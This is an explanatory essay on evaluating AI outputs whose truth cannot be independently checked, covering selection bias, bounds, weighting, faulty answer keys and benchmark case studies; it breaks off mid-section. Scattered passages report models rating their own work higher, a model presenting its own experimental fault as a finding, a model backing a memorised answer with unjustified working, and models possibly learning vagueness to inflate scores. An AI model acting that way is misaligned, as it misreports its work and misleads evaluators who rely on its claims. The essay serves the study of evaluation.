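# Evaluating Model Claims Where No Independent Ground Truth Exists

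## What makes a model's claim checkable

To evaluate an AI model, an evaluator gives it a set of tasks, marks its output and reports a score. Companies and governments use these scores to compare models, look for dangerous abilities and decide how far they can rely on a model's work. Most evaluations use tasks with known answers because these are easy to mark and leave little room for dispute. But people also give models tasks to which nobody has the answer, such as surveying a scattered medical literature or producing new mathematics. Much of the resulting work consists of statements that an evaluator cannot readily sort into true and false.

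A *claim* is a statement in a model's output that could be true or false. Its *ground truth* is the fact that makes it true or false, whether or not anyone knows that fact. An evaluator who knew the ground truth would grade the claim against it.

### How a standard evaluation works

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026), a physics test, shows the usual arrangement. Its organisers asked specialists for unpublished research problems with a solution that was "simple to verify but difficult to guess", and collected 50. One problem is to calculate how fast axions, which are hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a solid. A physicist would normally answer with a formula, but a marker might reject a correct formula written in an unfamiliar form. The organisers therefore supplied values for the quantities (a refractive index of 1.5, for instance) and asked for two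 numbers.

A *grader*, which may be a person, a program or another model, compares the model's output for each question with the *answer key*, the reference answers that the test treats as ground truth. The score is the share of outputs that match. Because people produce the answer key, it can contain mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems (98 per cent), but several of its answers counted as right only after the specialists had found mistakes in their own solutions.

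The choice of grader depends on the output. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the trade-offs. Code is fast and gives the same verdict every time, but it can reject valid answers in an unexpected form. Human experts set the standard but are expensive. A language model used as a grader, or *model judge*, can handle large amounts of free text, but its verdicts vary from run to run and need calibration against human verdicts. The guide also recommends writing tasks so that two experts working separately would agree on whether an answer passes. This is good advice for building a test, but it excludes any question on which experts disagree.

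Convenience narrows tests in other ways too. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that automating marking pushes evaluators to test what a machine can score instead of what they wanted to measure. The physicists acknowledge a similar limit in their own test. Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a verifiable answer appears only late in research, after someone has built a theory, asked a good question of it and turned the question into a calculation, so the 98 per cent figure covers only that last stage.

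### Why the check has to be independent

An answer key is useful because it doesn't come from the model being tested. An *independent check* is a way of marking a claim that relies neither on the model that made it nor on sources likely to share its errors. A *checkable claim* (others say "verifiable" or "gradeable") is one the evaluator can mark with an independent check. Checkability therefore depends on the evaluator as well as the claim. For example, a hospital can use its own patient files to check a statement about survival rates that a newspaper has to take on trust.

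If a check isn't independent of the model that produced the output, the same mistake can affect both the output and its grade. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, had seven models write data analyses and grade all of them, including their own, against a 26-item marking scheme. Models scored their own final submissions about 9 percentage points higher than the other models did. The other models' scores are not ground truth either, so the gap shows that self-grades differ from outside grades, but not how far either is from the truth.

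Checking a claim with a different model provides limited evidence because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models which failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that one group of ten model judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would, because the ten shared errors. A second model is an independent check only to the extent that its errors differ from the first model's, which an evaluator has to measure. Written sources can also share a model's errors. If a model learned a wrong date from an encyclopedia, every website that copied the encyclopedia will appear to confirm it.

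### Five ways in which the truth can be missing

Suppose a regional health authority asks a model for a report on a lung disease caused by dust in a former mining valley. The model searches the literature and returns forty pages containing about 300 claims. Many are easy to check, such as the year a mine closed, but five are hard to check, each for a different reason.

Suppose a model claims that the village at the head of a valley had 412 inhabitants in 1911. The village had a definite population that year, but no census return, parish register or tax roll from that period survives. Figures for neighbouring villages might make 4,000 implausible, but they could not show whether the true number was 412 or 430.

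Lung specialists who have read the same trials disagree about whether patients with moderate disease should try drug A before drug B. Part of the disagreement may be factual, if the trials were too small to show which drug prolongs life. Another part may remain after any trial, because drug A might add some months of life but cause worse side effects, and reasonable doctors and patients differ on whether the extra months are worth it.

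*By 2035 the valley will see fewer than 20 new diagnoses a year.* The outcome lies in the future.

*Across 600 published studies, the median time from first exposure to diagnosis is 22 years.* Anyone with access to the studies could check this claim by reading all 600, but no health authority will pay for that to settle one sentence. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) finds that one model-written research report can hold hundreds of verifiable statements and that a single hard one can take hours to resolve. Its collection of 944 marked claims, drawn from 20 reports, took more than 400 hours of expert work, or about 25 minutes a claim. At that rate, the valley report would occupy one specialist for over three working weeks. The specialist's verdicts could still be wrong. When Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers among the others, doctoral-level specialists working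 alone in their own fields marked only 60.8 per cent of them correctly. About four in five of those hidden claims contained a planted error, so the figure reflects missed errors more than false alarms.

*The method used here never understates a miner's risk by more than 5 per cent.* The model supports this with a proof several thousand pages long, which no available human can follow.

The last case has a famous real counterpart. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that a day later independent mathematicians announced that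 they had verified the steps with several proof-checking programs. Nobody has read the proof through, according to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), which quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The theorem is still checkable because the programs don't depend on Claude or on a reader's understanding. The valley report's proof is in ordinary prose and has no such check. Someone could translate it into Lean, but a person would still need to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the English sentence.

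### Whether a truth exists, and who knows it

What an evaluator can do about these claims depends on whether there is a truth to find, and on whether anybody has it.

When the choice between the two drugs depends on how much a month of life is worth, there is no correct answer to check against, and that part of the sentence is not, strictly speaking, a claim. Huang and colleagues label sentences that contain only opinion, moral judgement or vague speculation separately from "inconclusive" sentences, which make a factual claim that the evidence neither supports nor refutes. An evaluator cannot mark drug A as the correct answer, no matter how many experts choose it, but can still check the factual parts, such as survival and side effects, and whether the model told the reader that specialists disagree.

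The village's population in 1911 had a true value, even though the register that recorded it has burnt. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes ground truth in such cases as "unknown (but it exists)", and includes forecasts among them. The simplest way to check a forecast is to wait for the outcome. Waiting won't restore a burnt register, although an unexpected document may turn up in an archive. In the meantime, an evaluator can test whether the model's claims are consistent with each other. If the report gives the village 412 inhabitants in 1911 and elsewhere says that 430 of its residents worked underground that year, at least one of the two figures is wrong. This test can expose an error without anyone knowing the right answer, but it cannot show that 412 is right, because false claims can also be consistent with each other.

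A grader has the most options when someone else already knows the truth. If a university team keeps a database of the 600 studies, the health authority can ask it for the median. If no such database exists, nobody knows the median yet, but the authority could pay to have it calculated. It would cost less to check a random sample of the report's claims or to estimate the median from a random sample of the studies.

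Experimenters also create this situation on purpose, by withholding a known answer from a grader to see how well it does without it. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) did this in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, using questions about solar cells whose answers they had computed from a database. Their strongest model judge reached the right verdict on 99.4 per cent of outputs with the answer key and 84.9 per cent without it. About 80 per cent of the outputs were wrong, so a judge that rejected every output would have scored nearly as well as the one without the key.

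Research on *scalable oversight*, meaning methods to let a weaker overseer judge the work of a stronger model, depends on the same device. Because no model yet surpassed people across the board, Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) proposed experiments on tasks that human specialists can do but that neither other people nor the models of the day could do unaided. Non-specialists supervise the model, and the specialists' knowledge shows whether they succeeded. Such experiments measure how well a method works when somebody knows the answer. Anyone who relies on the method for the village, or for a proof that nobody can follow, assumes that it works equally well when nobody knows the answer.

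### One claim, or the model on average

Chess engines have played better than any human for many years, as their wins show. Yet Fluri and colleagues observe that humans who can judge an engine over whole games cannot tell whether a particular move was right. The score measures average performance, and an engine can win despite playing a bad move.

The Riemann proof is the reverse case. The proof-checkers settled one claim, and nobody had to know how often Claude is right about mathematics.

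An authority choosing between two models needs to know their average accuracy, but the average gives only limited help to an official about to act on a single claim, such as the 22-year median. If a model is known to be right in 95 per cent of its claims, a report with 300 claims will contain about 15 false ones, with nothing to mark them out. The 95 per cent must also have come from claims that somebody could check, so selection bias may cause it to overstate the model's accuracy on obscure matters such as the village.

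Some claims can be checked only as a group. If the model had put the chance of fewer than 20 diagnoses at 70 per cent, the outcome in 2035 would not show whether that figure was right, because events with a 30 per cent chance happen fairly often. An evaluator would need many such forecasts to see whether events the model rates at 70 per cent happen roughly 70 per cent of the time.

### Why the matter is more pressing in 2026

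Models now do work in which claims of this sort are common. They write research reports on specialist questions, and for under three dollars they perform calculations that would take a world expert up to about a day. One model also helped produce the Riemann proof. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that mathematicians are still scrambling to understand it.

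Tests of such work still favour what is easy to mark. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, finds that tests built on short verifiable answers do not carry over to long reports with many claims. Tests designed for reports leave out claims that are hard to check. Huang and colleagues told their expert question writers to avoid predictions, matters of opinion and anything unverifiable, which would have ruled out asking for the 2035 forecast. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) instructs its automated fact-checker to focus on "core, publicly verifiable claims" and to answer "Unknown" where information is lacking, so the fact-checker would either skip the figure of 412 inhabitants for the village or mark it "Unknown".

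## How scoring only checkable claims biases a score

Suppose the health authority wants to choose between two models. It asks each model for a set of reports, and each set contains 500 claims. The authority's staff can independently check 300 claims in each set. Model A is right about 276 of its 300 and model B about 264, so the authority buys A.

Now suppose an all-knowing marker checked the other 200 claims in each set and found that A got 100 of them right and B got 150 right.

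| | 300 checkable claims | 200 other claims | All 500 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 50% | 75.2% |
| Model B | 88% | 75% | 82.8% |

Over all 500 claims, B is more accurate by 7.6 percentage points. The staff made no marking errors but still chose the worse model. Their mistake was *selection bias*, which occurs when the outputs an evaluator scores differ systematically from the outputs left unscored.

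### The size of the error

Let p be the share of a model's claims that the evaluator can check, a₁ the model's accuracy on those claims and a₀ its accuracy on the rest. Its accuracy over all claims is

p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀

The evaluator reports a₁. Subtracting the true accuracy from the reported one gives the error:

a₁ − [p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀] = (1 − p)(a₁ − a₀)

The error in the score is the share of claims that nobody checked, multiplied by the model's accuracy on checked claims minus its accuracy on unchecked claims. This is 0.4 × 42, or 16.8 points, for model A and 0.4 × 13, or 5.2 points, for model B. The error is zero if the evaluator can check everything, or if the model is equally accurate on both kinds of claim. If a model is more accurate on the unchecked claims, the error is negative and the score understates its accuracy.

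Checking more claims of the same kind doesn't reduce the bias. With 30,000 checkable claims instead of 300, the authority would know A's 92 per cent more precisely, but the figure would still be 16.8 points too high.

A small lead on the uncheckable claims can reverse a ranking. A leads by 4 points on the checkable claims, which make up 60 per cent of the total, so that lead is worth 2.4 points overall. B overtakes A if it leads by more than 6 points on the other 40 per cent. If the authority could check only 30 per cent of the claims, a lead of less than 2 points on the rest would be enough.

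In practice p also differs between models, because each writes its own report, and the staff can check more of a report full of dates and citations than of one full of loose generalisations. If a developer trains a model to raise its score on checkable claims, the model may learn to be vague wherever it is likely to be wrong. Its a₁ would rise and its p would fall, and a reader who saw only the score would take this for an improvement.

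One reason to expect a₁ to be higher than a₀ is that a fact that appears in hundreds of sources is easy both for a model to learn and for an evaluator to check. Training may widen the difference. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, suggest that models have improved so fast at mathematics partly because a machine can easily verify the answers, which gives developers a reliable signal to train on. Developers have no such signal for claims that evaluators can't check.

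### Bounds when nobody can mark the rest

The authority doesn't know a₀, but it knows that a₀ lies somewhere between 0 and 100 per cent. Putting those two extremes into the formula gives the lowest and highest values that the overall accuracy could take:

p·a₁ ≤ overall accuracy ≤ p·a₁ + (1 − p)

The range is 55.2 to 95.2 per cent for model A and 52.8 to 92.8 per cent for model B. Its width always equals the unchecked share, here 40 percentage points. Economists often call these Manski bounds, after Charles Manski, who developed them for surveys and social programmes with missing data.

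The two ranges overlap almost completely, so the test alone cannot show which model is better. The authority could be sure that A was better, whatever the unchecked claims turned out to be, only if A led by more than 67 points on the checkable claims. If 95 per cent of the claims were checkable, a lead of a little over 5 points would be enough.

An evaluator can narrow the range by adding assumptions. If A is no more accurate on the unchecked claims than on the checked ones, its overall accuracy is at most 92 per cent. If it is right about at least half of the unchecked claims, its overall accuracy is at least 75.2 per cent. These assumptions may be reasonable, but nothing in the test supports them, and for a reader who rejects them the range is still 40 points wide.

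Paying to check some of the remaining claims is a better way to narrow the range. If specialists settled a random 50 of A's 200 unchecked claims, the results would usually put A's accuracy on the 200 within about 12 points, and its overall accuracy within about 5. At *DeepFact*'s average of 25 minutes a claim, this would take about 21 hours, and some of the verdicts could still be wrong. Some claims also can't be settled however much the authority spends. If 20 of the 500 are like the village's population in 1911, for which no record survives, at least 4 points of uncertainty will remain.

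### Weighting by the chance of being checked

An evaluator who checks some kinds of claim more often than others can correct for this by giving more weight to checked claims that had a lower chance of being checked. A claim that had a one-in-five chance gets a weight of 5 because it stands for five claims. The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson set out this method in 1952.

Suppose the staff check all 300 of A's claims that are easy to check and a random 40 of the 200 that are hard to check. A gets 276 of the easy claims and 20 of the hard ones right. The raw score is 296 out of 340, or 87 per cent. With weights, each easy claim counts once and each hard claim counts five times, which gives 276 + 100 = 376 out of 500, or 75.2 per cent, the true figure.

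The method fails when some claims have no chance of being checked. Those claims never enter the sample, so no weight can make up for their absence, and the formula would require dividing by zero. The weighted score then describes only the claims that had some chance of being checked, although it may look like a score for the whole report.

Weighting the checked claims also fails to correct the score when the chance of a check depends on whether the claim is true. Suppose A makes 100 claims about unpublished results, of which 50 are true, and the authority writes to the scientists concerned. People reply more readily to correct a mistake than to confirm a correct statement, so the authority gets replies on 40 of the false claims and only 10 of the true ones. A appears to be right 20 per cent of the time, when the real figure is 50 per cent. Because half the claims got replies, the authority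 gives each of those a weight of 2, which leaves the score at 20 per cent. The correct weights are 5 for a true claim and 1.25 for a false one, but the authority can't calculate them without knowing how many of the unanswered claims were true. The same problem arises when a search finds no evidence for or against a claim.

### Verification bias and selective labels

The same problem arises in medicine. To measure the accuracy of a new diagnostic test, researchers compare its results with those of a definitive procedure such as a biopsy. But a biopsy is unpleasant and sometimes risky, so doctors mostly perform it on patients who tested positive. In 1983 Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for the resulting *verification bias*, a form of selection bias that arises when whether a case is checked thoroughly depends on an initial result.

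In an invented example of this effect, 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. The test detects 80 of them and misses 20, and it wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Doctors biopsy all 170 patients with a positive result, but only one in ten of the 830 with a negative result. Those 83 biopsies find 2 of the 20 missed cases. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the test appears to detect 80 of 82 cases, or 98 per cent, when it actually detects 80 per cent. It also appears to clear only 47 per cent of healthy patients, when it actually clears 90 per cent.

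Begg and Greenes's correction applies the biopsy findings to everyone with the same test result. Two cases among the 83 biopsied negative patients imply 20 among all 830, which restores the true figure of 80 detected cases out of 100. The correction works as long as doctors choose whom to biopsy based only on the test result and other recorded information. If they also biopsy people who look ill despite a negative result, the 83 are no longer typical of the 830 and the corrected figure will be wrong.

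An evaluation of language models can go wrong in the same way. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) gave 150 mathematics questions to three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models. When a program compared the answers with the answer key, DeepSeek scored 7.89 points lower than Qwen. Yang and Hou then had three model judges review answers the program had failed, covering 93 per cent of DeepSeek's failures but only 31 per cent of Qwen's. After Yang and Hou gave credit for the answers that all three judges considered correct, DeepSeek scored 6.89 points higher than Qwen.

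Yang and Hou warn that their design can't separate the effect of unequal checking from that of the change of grader, but their counts suggest that the grader mattered more to the reversal. Of the 53 Qwen failures that the judges never saw, 49 had reached the length limit before giving a final answer, so there was no answer to accept. If the other four were all correct, Qwen would gain only 0.9 of a point. Most of the swing came from DeepSeek answers that the program had rejected and the judges accepted. Nobody rechecked the answers the program had passed, so the re-check could only raise a score, a weakness common to audits that cover only the answers marked wrong.

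Pretrial release decisions in the United States provide another precedent. An algorithm might make these decisions better than judges do, but researchers can see whether a defendant would have returned to court only if a judge released them. In 2017 Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and co-authors called this the "selective labels" problem. Weighting released defendants by what is in their files doesn't solve it, because judges also notice things in the courtroom that nobody writes down. A released defendant may therefore be more likely to return to court than a jailed defendant with an identical file would have been.

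Their solution relies on some judges being more lenient than others. If a court assigns cases roughly at random, researchers can start with the defendants whom a lenient judge released and let the algorithm choose which of them to jail, until it has jailed as large a share as a stricter judge did. They then compare how many of the defendants left free by the algorithm and by the stricter judge failed to return to court. Every outcome in this comparison is known. The method can't assess the algorithm on people whom even the most lenient judge would have jailed.

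The health authority would face the same problem if it acted on a model's advice only when a doctor found it convincing. It would then learn the results only of advice that had convinced a doctor.

Records of how people use models have a similar flaw. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and then rates its summaries highly. The ratings partly reflect who chose the model. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that, under stated assumptions, a small experiment that assigns models to users at random is enough to estimate each model's average rating, provided the researchers can also run stored requests through every model. The log can make the estimate more precise, but it cannot replace the random assignment, however large it is. Their theorem is about how users choose models and the authority's problem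 is about how evaluators choose claims, but in both cases a small random sample can provide information that a large convenience sample lacks.

### Selection when people write a test

Much of the selection happens before any model is tested. For GPQA, a widely used set of multiple-choice science questions that David Rein and co-authors released in 2023, specialists wrote each question and other specialists tried to answer it. Its best-known subset, the 198-question "Diamond" set, generally includes a question only if both specialists who tried it answered correctly and most skilled non-specialists did not. This rule makes the answer key trustworthy, but it also removes questions on which specialists disagree, which need their own statistical methods.

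Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 difficult questions published in 2025, asked contributors for short, unambiguous answers that a marker could easily verify, and ruled out open-ended questions. It also dropped questions that the leading models of the time could already answer. This second filter probably makes a model's score on the exam lower than its accuracy on ordinary checkable questions in the same subject, so the score is a poor estimate even of a₁. Question selection can therefore make a model look worse as well as better.

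QFT-Bench, a test that Liu and colleagues published in October 2026, shows the process in detail. It has 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical language of particle physics, each of which had to have an answer that fits in a single formula. The physicists tried their first versions on the model Claude Sonnet 5 and looked for problems that left an assumption unstated or a term undefined. They rewrote those problems, for instance by specifying the direction of a path of integration. This made the marking fair, but the finished test no longer measures whether a model can notice a missing assumption and choose a convention without help, as a physicist doing research has to.

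How much of a test counts as checkable also depends on the grader. QFT-Bench first uses a program that tests whether two formulas are mathematically equivalent. If the program can't confirm a match, a model judge compares the answer with a worked reference solution. The program alone accepted 68 per cent of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 85.3 per cent of those from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. With the judge added, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100 per cent and Gemini 98.7 per cent. Using only the program would have put Gemini 17 points ahead. The judge may have been too generous to some answers, but it had the reference solution for comparison, and an unfamiliar form is a common reason for a program to reject a correct formula.

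### Marking only the final answer

A physics calculation contains dozens of claims, one for nearly every line, but most tests mark only the final answer. On QFT-Bench, 12 of 39 models got more than 95 per cent of the final answers right. Liu and colleagues then had a model judge read the working behind the correct answers. On average across the models, the working did not justify the answer in 7.2 per cent of cases.

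In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to derive a quantity called the central charge, which depends on a parameter of the theory. The last line of its working simplifies to a value that doesn't depend on the parameter. The model then gave the correct formula, with a remark about "careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)". It had probably learned the formula in training. In another case, Llama 4 Maverick worked out one entry of a matrix, then used a different, correct entry in the next step without explaining the change.

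The rate was roughly 20 to 40 per cent for Llama models and close to zero for several of the strongest models. These figures depend on a model judge, which may miss subtle errors or flag steps that a physicist would accept as obvious. They also exclude answers with little or no working, which the judge skipped.

Bad working behind a correct answer does little harm on a textbook problem. But nobody has the answer to a new problem, so a physicist has to decide from the working whether to believe the result. A final-answer score is weak evidence that the working can be trusted, particularly for models that often reach textbook answers from memory.

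Marking only the end of the output can also hide correct work. One problem was to find the lowest-energy states of a theory. Claude Sonnet 5 found them but didn't put them in the required box, so Liu and colleagues marked the answer wrong.

### Work that people graded by hand

To find out how much automatic scoring leaves out, someone has to grade the rest by hand. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, began doing this with its own work in 2026. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that benchmarks have to run quickly and automatically, which restricts them to tidy tasks with a clear end. It compares researchers to someone searching under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Its author gave models three tasks from his own job. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that looked acceptable but had so many small faults that he would rather have started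 again.

In a larger trial in October, the group gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. The graders used a rubric that listed the requirements an employee's work would have to meet.

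In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could hand over the task, but at 65 per cent someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A program could have confirmed the 22 per cent figure, but it took someone who understood the experiment to see that a fault in the set-up had caused it.

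The two tests use different tasks and different units, so the gap between 65 per cent here and over 95 per cent on QFT-Bench doesn't measure selection bias. Some of the rubric's requirements are easier than others. Hong and colleagues also removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, which would tend to lower the average.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 166, and the two tied on Epoch's hand-graded tasks. Within weeks both had successors, which Hong (2026) evaluated in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models tested met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on the index. Anyone who chose between them by the index would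 have missed a large difference in how well they did Epoch's work.

Selection is one explanation for the 17 points, since benchmarks leave out the kind of judgement that the hand-graded tasks require. Chance is another, because the trial had so few tasks. Epoch's graders also wanted work that suited Epoch, down to the style of its charts, so another employer might have preferred the other model.

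The two models may also differ in ways that ordinary benchmarks already show. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks the index down by subject for the earlier pair. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. Two models with similar totals can have different strengths, and a set of tasks that happens to favour one of those strengths will give them different scores even if a program could mark every task.

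*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used a different set of professional tasks, 206 from fields such as chip design, law and finance, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. The 17-point gap is therefore weak evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at professional work in general, though it is still good evidence that an index can conceal differences.

Models score much lower on freelance work. Human evaluators for the Remote Labor Index compare a model's finished project, such as an architectural drawing or an animation, with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8 per cent of projects. The figure is low partly because a project counts only if all of it is good enough, and partly because many projects involve video or three-dimensional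 design, which may be harder for models than writing or code.

### Tests and human review of the same code

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had people review the same work that a program had marked, which avoided the problem of comparing different tasks. Programmers often check code with automated tests, which run the code and compare the results with the expected ones. A model that submits a change to software is in effect claiming that the change solves the problem and is fit to use. The tests check only the first part of that claim, and only for the cases their writers thought of.

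METR's *Research Update* (2025) looked at 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR randomly picked one attempt at each task and reviewed it by hand for five kinds of fault, including missing functions and inadequate tests. Models from early 2025 often wrote working code that the projects could not use without further effort. METR advised against taking the exact numbers too seriously because there were only 18 tasks.

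A larger study followed in March 2026. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real faults in open-source software and the projects' own tests automatically check the fixes. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 model-written changes to three projects, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) concludes that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. On average, their acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test score, according to daily.dev's summary of the same title.

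Maintainers are inconsistent too, and might reject good work. To allow for this, the researchers mixed in human-written changes known to be good, as LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests* describes. For example, if maintainers approved 80 per cent of those and 40 per cent of the models' changes, the models would be doing half as well as people, and the 20 per cent of human-written changes rejected would reflect the maintainers' own inconsistency. The estimate of roughly one half already includes such an adjustment.

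It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from things a test cannot check. Maintainers rejected some changes for poor code quality, which is partly a matter of taste. They rejected others for breaking unrelated code or failing to do their main job, faults that better tests could have caught. METR doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on what the models can do, because the models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would get comments from the maintainers and try again.

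OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests in open-source projects can also be too strict, because programmers write them to check one particular solution and they may reject another that works equally well. METR's finding covers changes that passed the tests, so it doesn't measure how many good changes failed them. The true difference between test scores and usefulness could therefore be smaller than the rejections of passing changes suggest.

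### The case for checkable tests

Evaluators who grade by hand also recognise the advantages of automatic marking. METR notes that it makes a new system easy to evaluate, and Epoch AI accepts that its approach gives up some rigour. A program also applies the same rule to models released months apart, whereas human graders may change their standards without noticing. A cheap test with a consistent bias can be more useful for tracking progress than an expensive test of 11 tasks.

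A test of checkable claims may also predict how models do on the rest. Suppose that every model is less accurate on unchecked claims by the same amount. The error (1 − p)(a₁ − a₀) is then the same for every model with the same p, so their scores are all too high but their ranking is correct. In the authority's case, accuracy was lower on unchecked claims by 42 points for A and only 13 for B, which reversed the ranking. Choosing the better model therefore requires a weaker assumption than relying on its reports, because an official who reads "92 per cent" will trust the model too much even when the ranking is correct.

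Some evidence suggests that abilities are correlated. In Epoch AI's October trial, the two leaders on the hand-graded tasks also ranked near the top of the index, and Mantell and Stewart report that models with publicly available weights, which generally score lower on benchmarks, struggled even with well-defined work. On the Remote Labor Index, the best result rose from 2.5 per cent at launch to 15.8 per cent while benchmark scores were also rising. Benchmarks seem to separate strong models from weak ones fairly well, but the 17-point gap in November suggests they are less helpful for choosing between two leading models, which is the choice many buyers face.

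Comparisons over time are valid only if the difference between a₁ and a₀ stays the same from one generation of models to the next. Training could change that difference, because developers can train models on checkable tasks and, as Hong and colleagues observe, sometimes train them for the benchmarks themselves. There is a hint of such a change in METR's study, where the maintainers' verdicts may have improved more slowly than the test scores, although daily.dev describes this finding as weaker than the main one.

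An evaluator can watch for drift by running the test of easily checked claims on every new model, hand-grading a small random sample of the remaining claims, and seeing whether the difference has changed. Publishing p beside the score would also let readers work out the bounds. But for a claim such as the village's population in 1911, no sample can be used to measure the difference, so extending a model's score to it relies entirely on the assumption that abilities move together.

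## When the answer key is less accurate than the model

In the comparison of models A and B, the health authority's staff marked every checkable claim correctly, but real evaluators make mistakes, and so do the specialists who write answer keys. A few wrong reference answers hardly matter when models fail half the test, but once a model is right more often than the key, most of its apparent errors can be errors in the key.

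### What a faulty key does to a score

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability a, and a share e of the reference answers is wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, the model gives a correct answer that matches the key with probability a(1 − e). It can also match a wrong reference answer by making the same mistake as the person who wrote it. If s is the chance that two wrong answers to a question coincide, the expected score is

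a(1 − e) + (1 − a)·e·s

If a is 95 per cent and e is 10 per cent, the first term is 85.5 per cent and the second adds at most half a percentage point. A model that never made a mistake would score 90 per cent on the same key, and a reader who trusted the key would think the model had failed one question in ten.

The errors are correlated if the model learned from the same faulty textbook as the key's writers, or from a leaked copy of the key. If 10 per cent of the key is wrong, a model that repeats all the key's mistakes and gets everything else right scores 100 per cent, although its true accuracy is 90 per cent. A flawless model scores 90 per cent. An evaluator who knows the key's error rate can therefore treat any score above 90 per cent as evidence of shared mistakes.

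Independence also fails if the wrong reference answers are mostly on hard questions, where the model also makes more mistakes. The score then falls by less than the formula predicts, and an evaluator who divides the score by 1 − e to recover the model's accuracy will overestimate it.

A wrong answer key can favour the wrong models, as a contest problem about a dragon dance shows. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used prize-winning papers as the key for 18 problems from student modelling contests. In the dragon dance problem, a chain of linked benches winds along a curve, and the solver has to find the fastest the dragon's head can move without any bench handle exceeding 2 metres per second. The prize-winning paper gave 1.406 metres per second because its writers checked the handles only at whole seconds and missed a peak at 14.48 seconds, when one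 handle moves 1.6048 times as fast as the head. At the paper's speed, that handle would reach 2.26 metres per second. The correct answer is 2 divided by 1.6048, or 1.246 metres per second.

Twelve models gave the correct figure and scored 49.82 per cent on the task, while two gave the paper's figure and scored 100 per cent. The models had no internet access, so those two may have learned the figure in training or taken the same whole-second shortcut.

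A faulty scoring program can distort results as much as a faulty answer key. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes one such program, used on 96 questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks. Correcting the program, without changing the models' answers or the key, raised the number accepted from 8 or 9 to between 87 and 91, depending on the model.

### An audit of six physics tests

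By 2026 physicists were reporting that models did well in the physicists' own work, yet the models still scored low on physics benchmarks. To find out why, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had faculty members and graduate researchers audit text-only questions from six benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a study led from Yale University. Three of the benchmarks (UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics) draw on textbooks, examinations and similar exercises. Specialists wrote the other three: the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, CMT-Benchmark (the theory of solids and other condensed matter) and CritPt (research-level physics).

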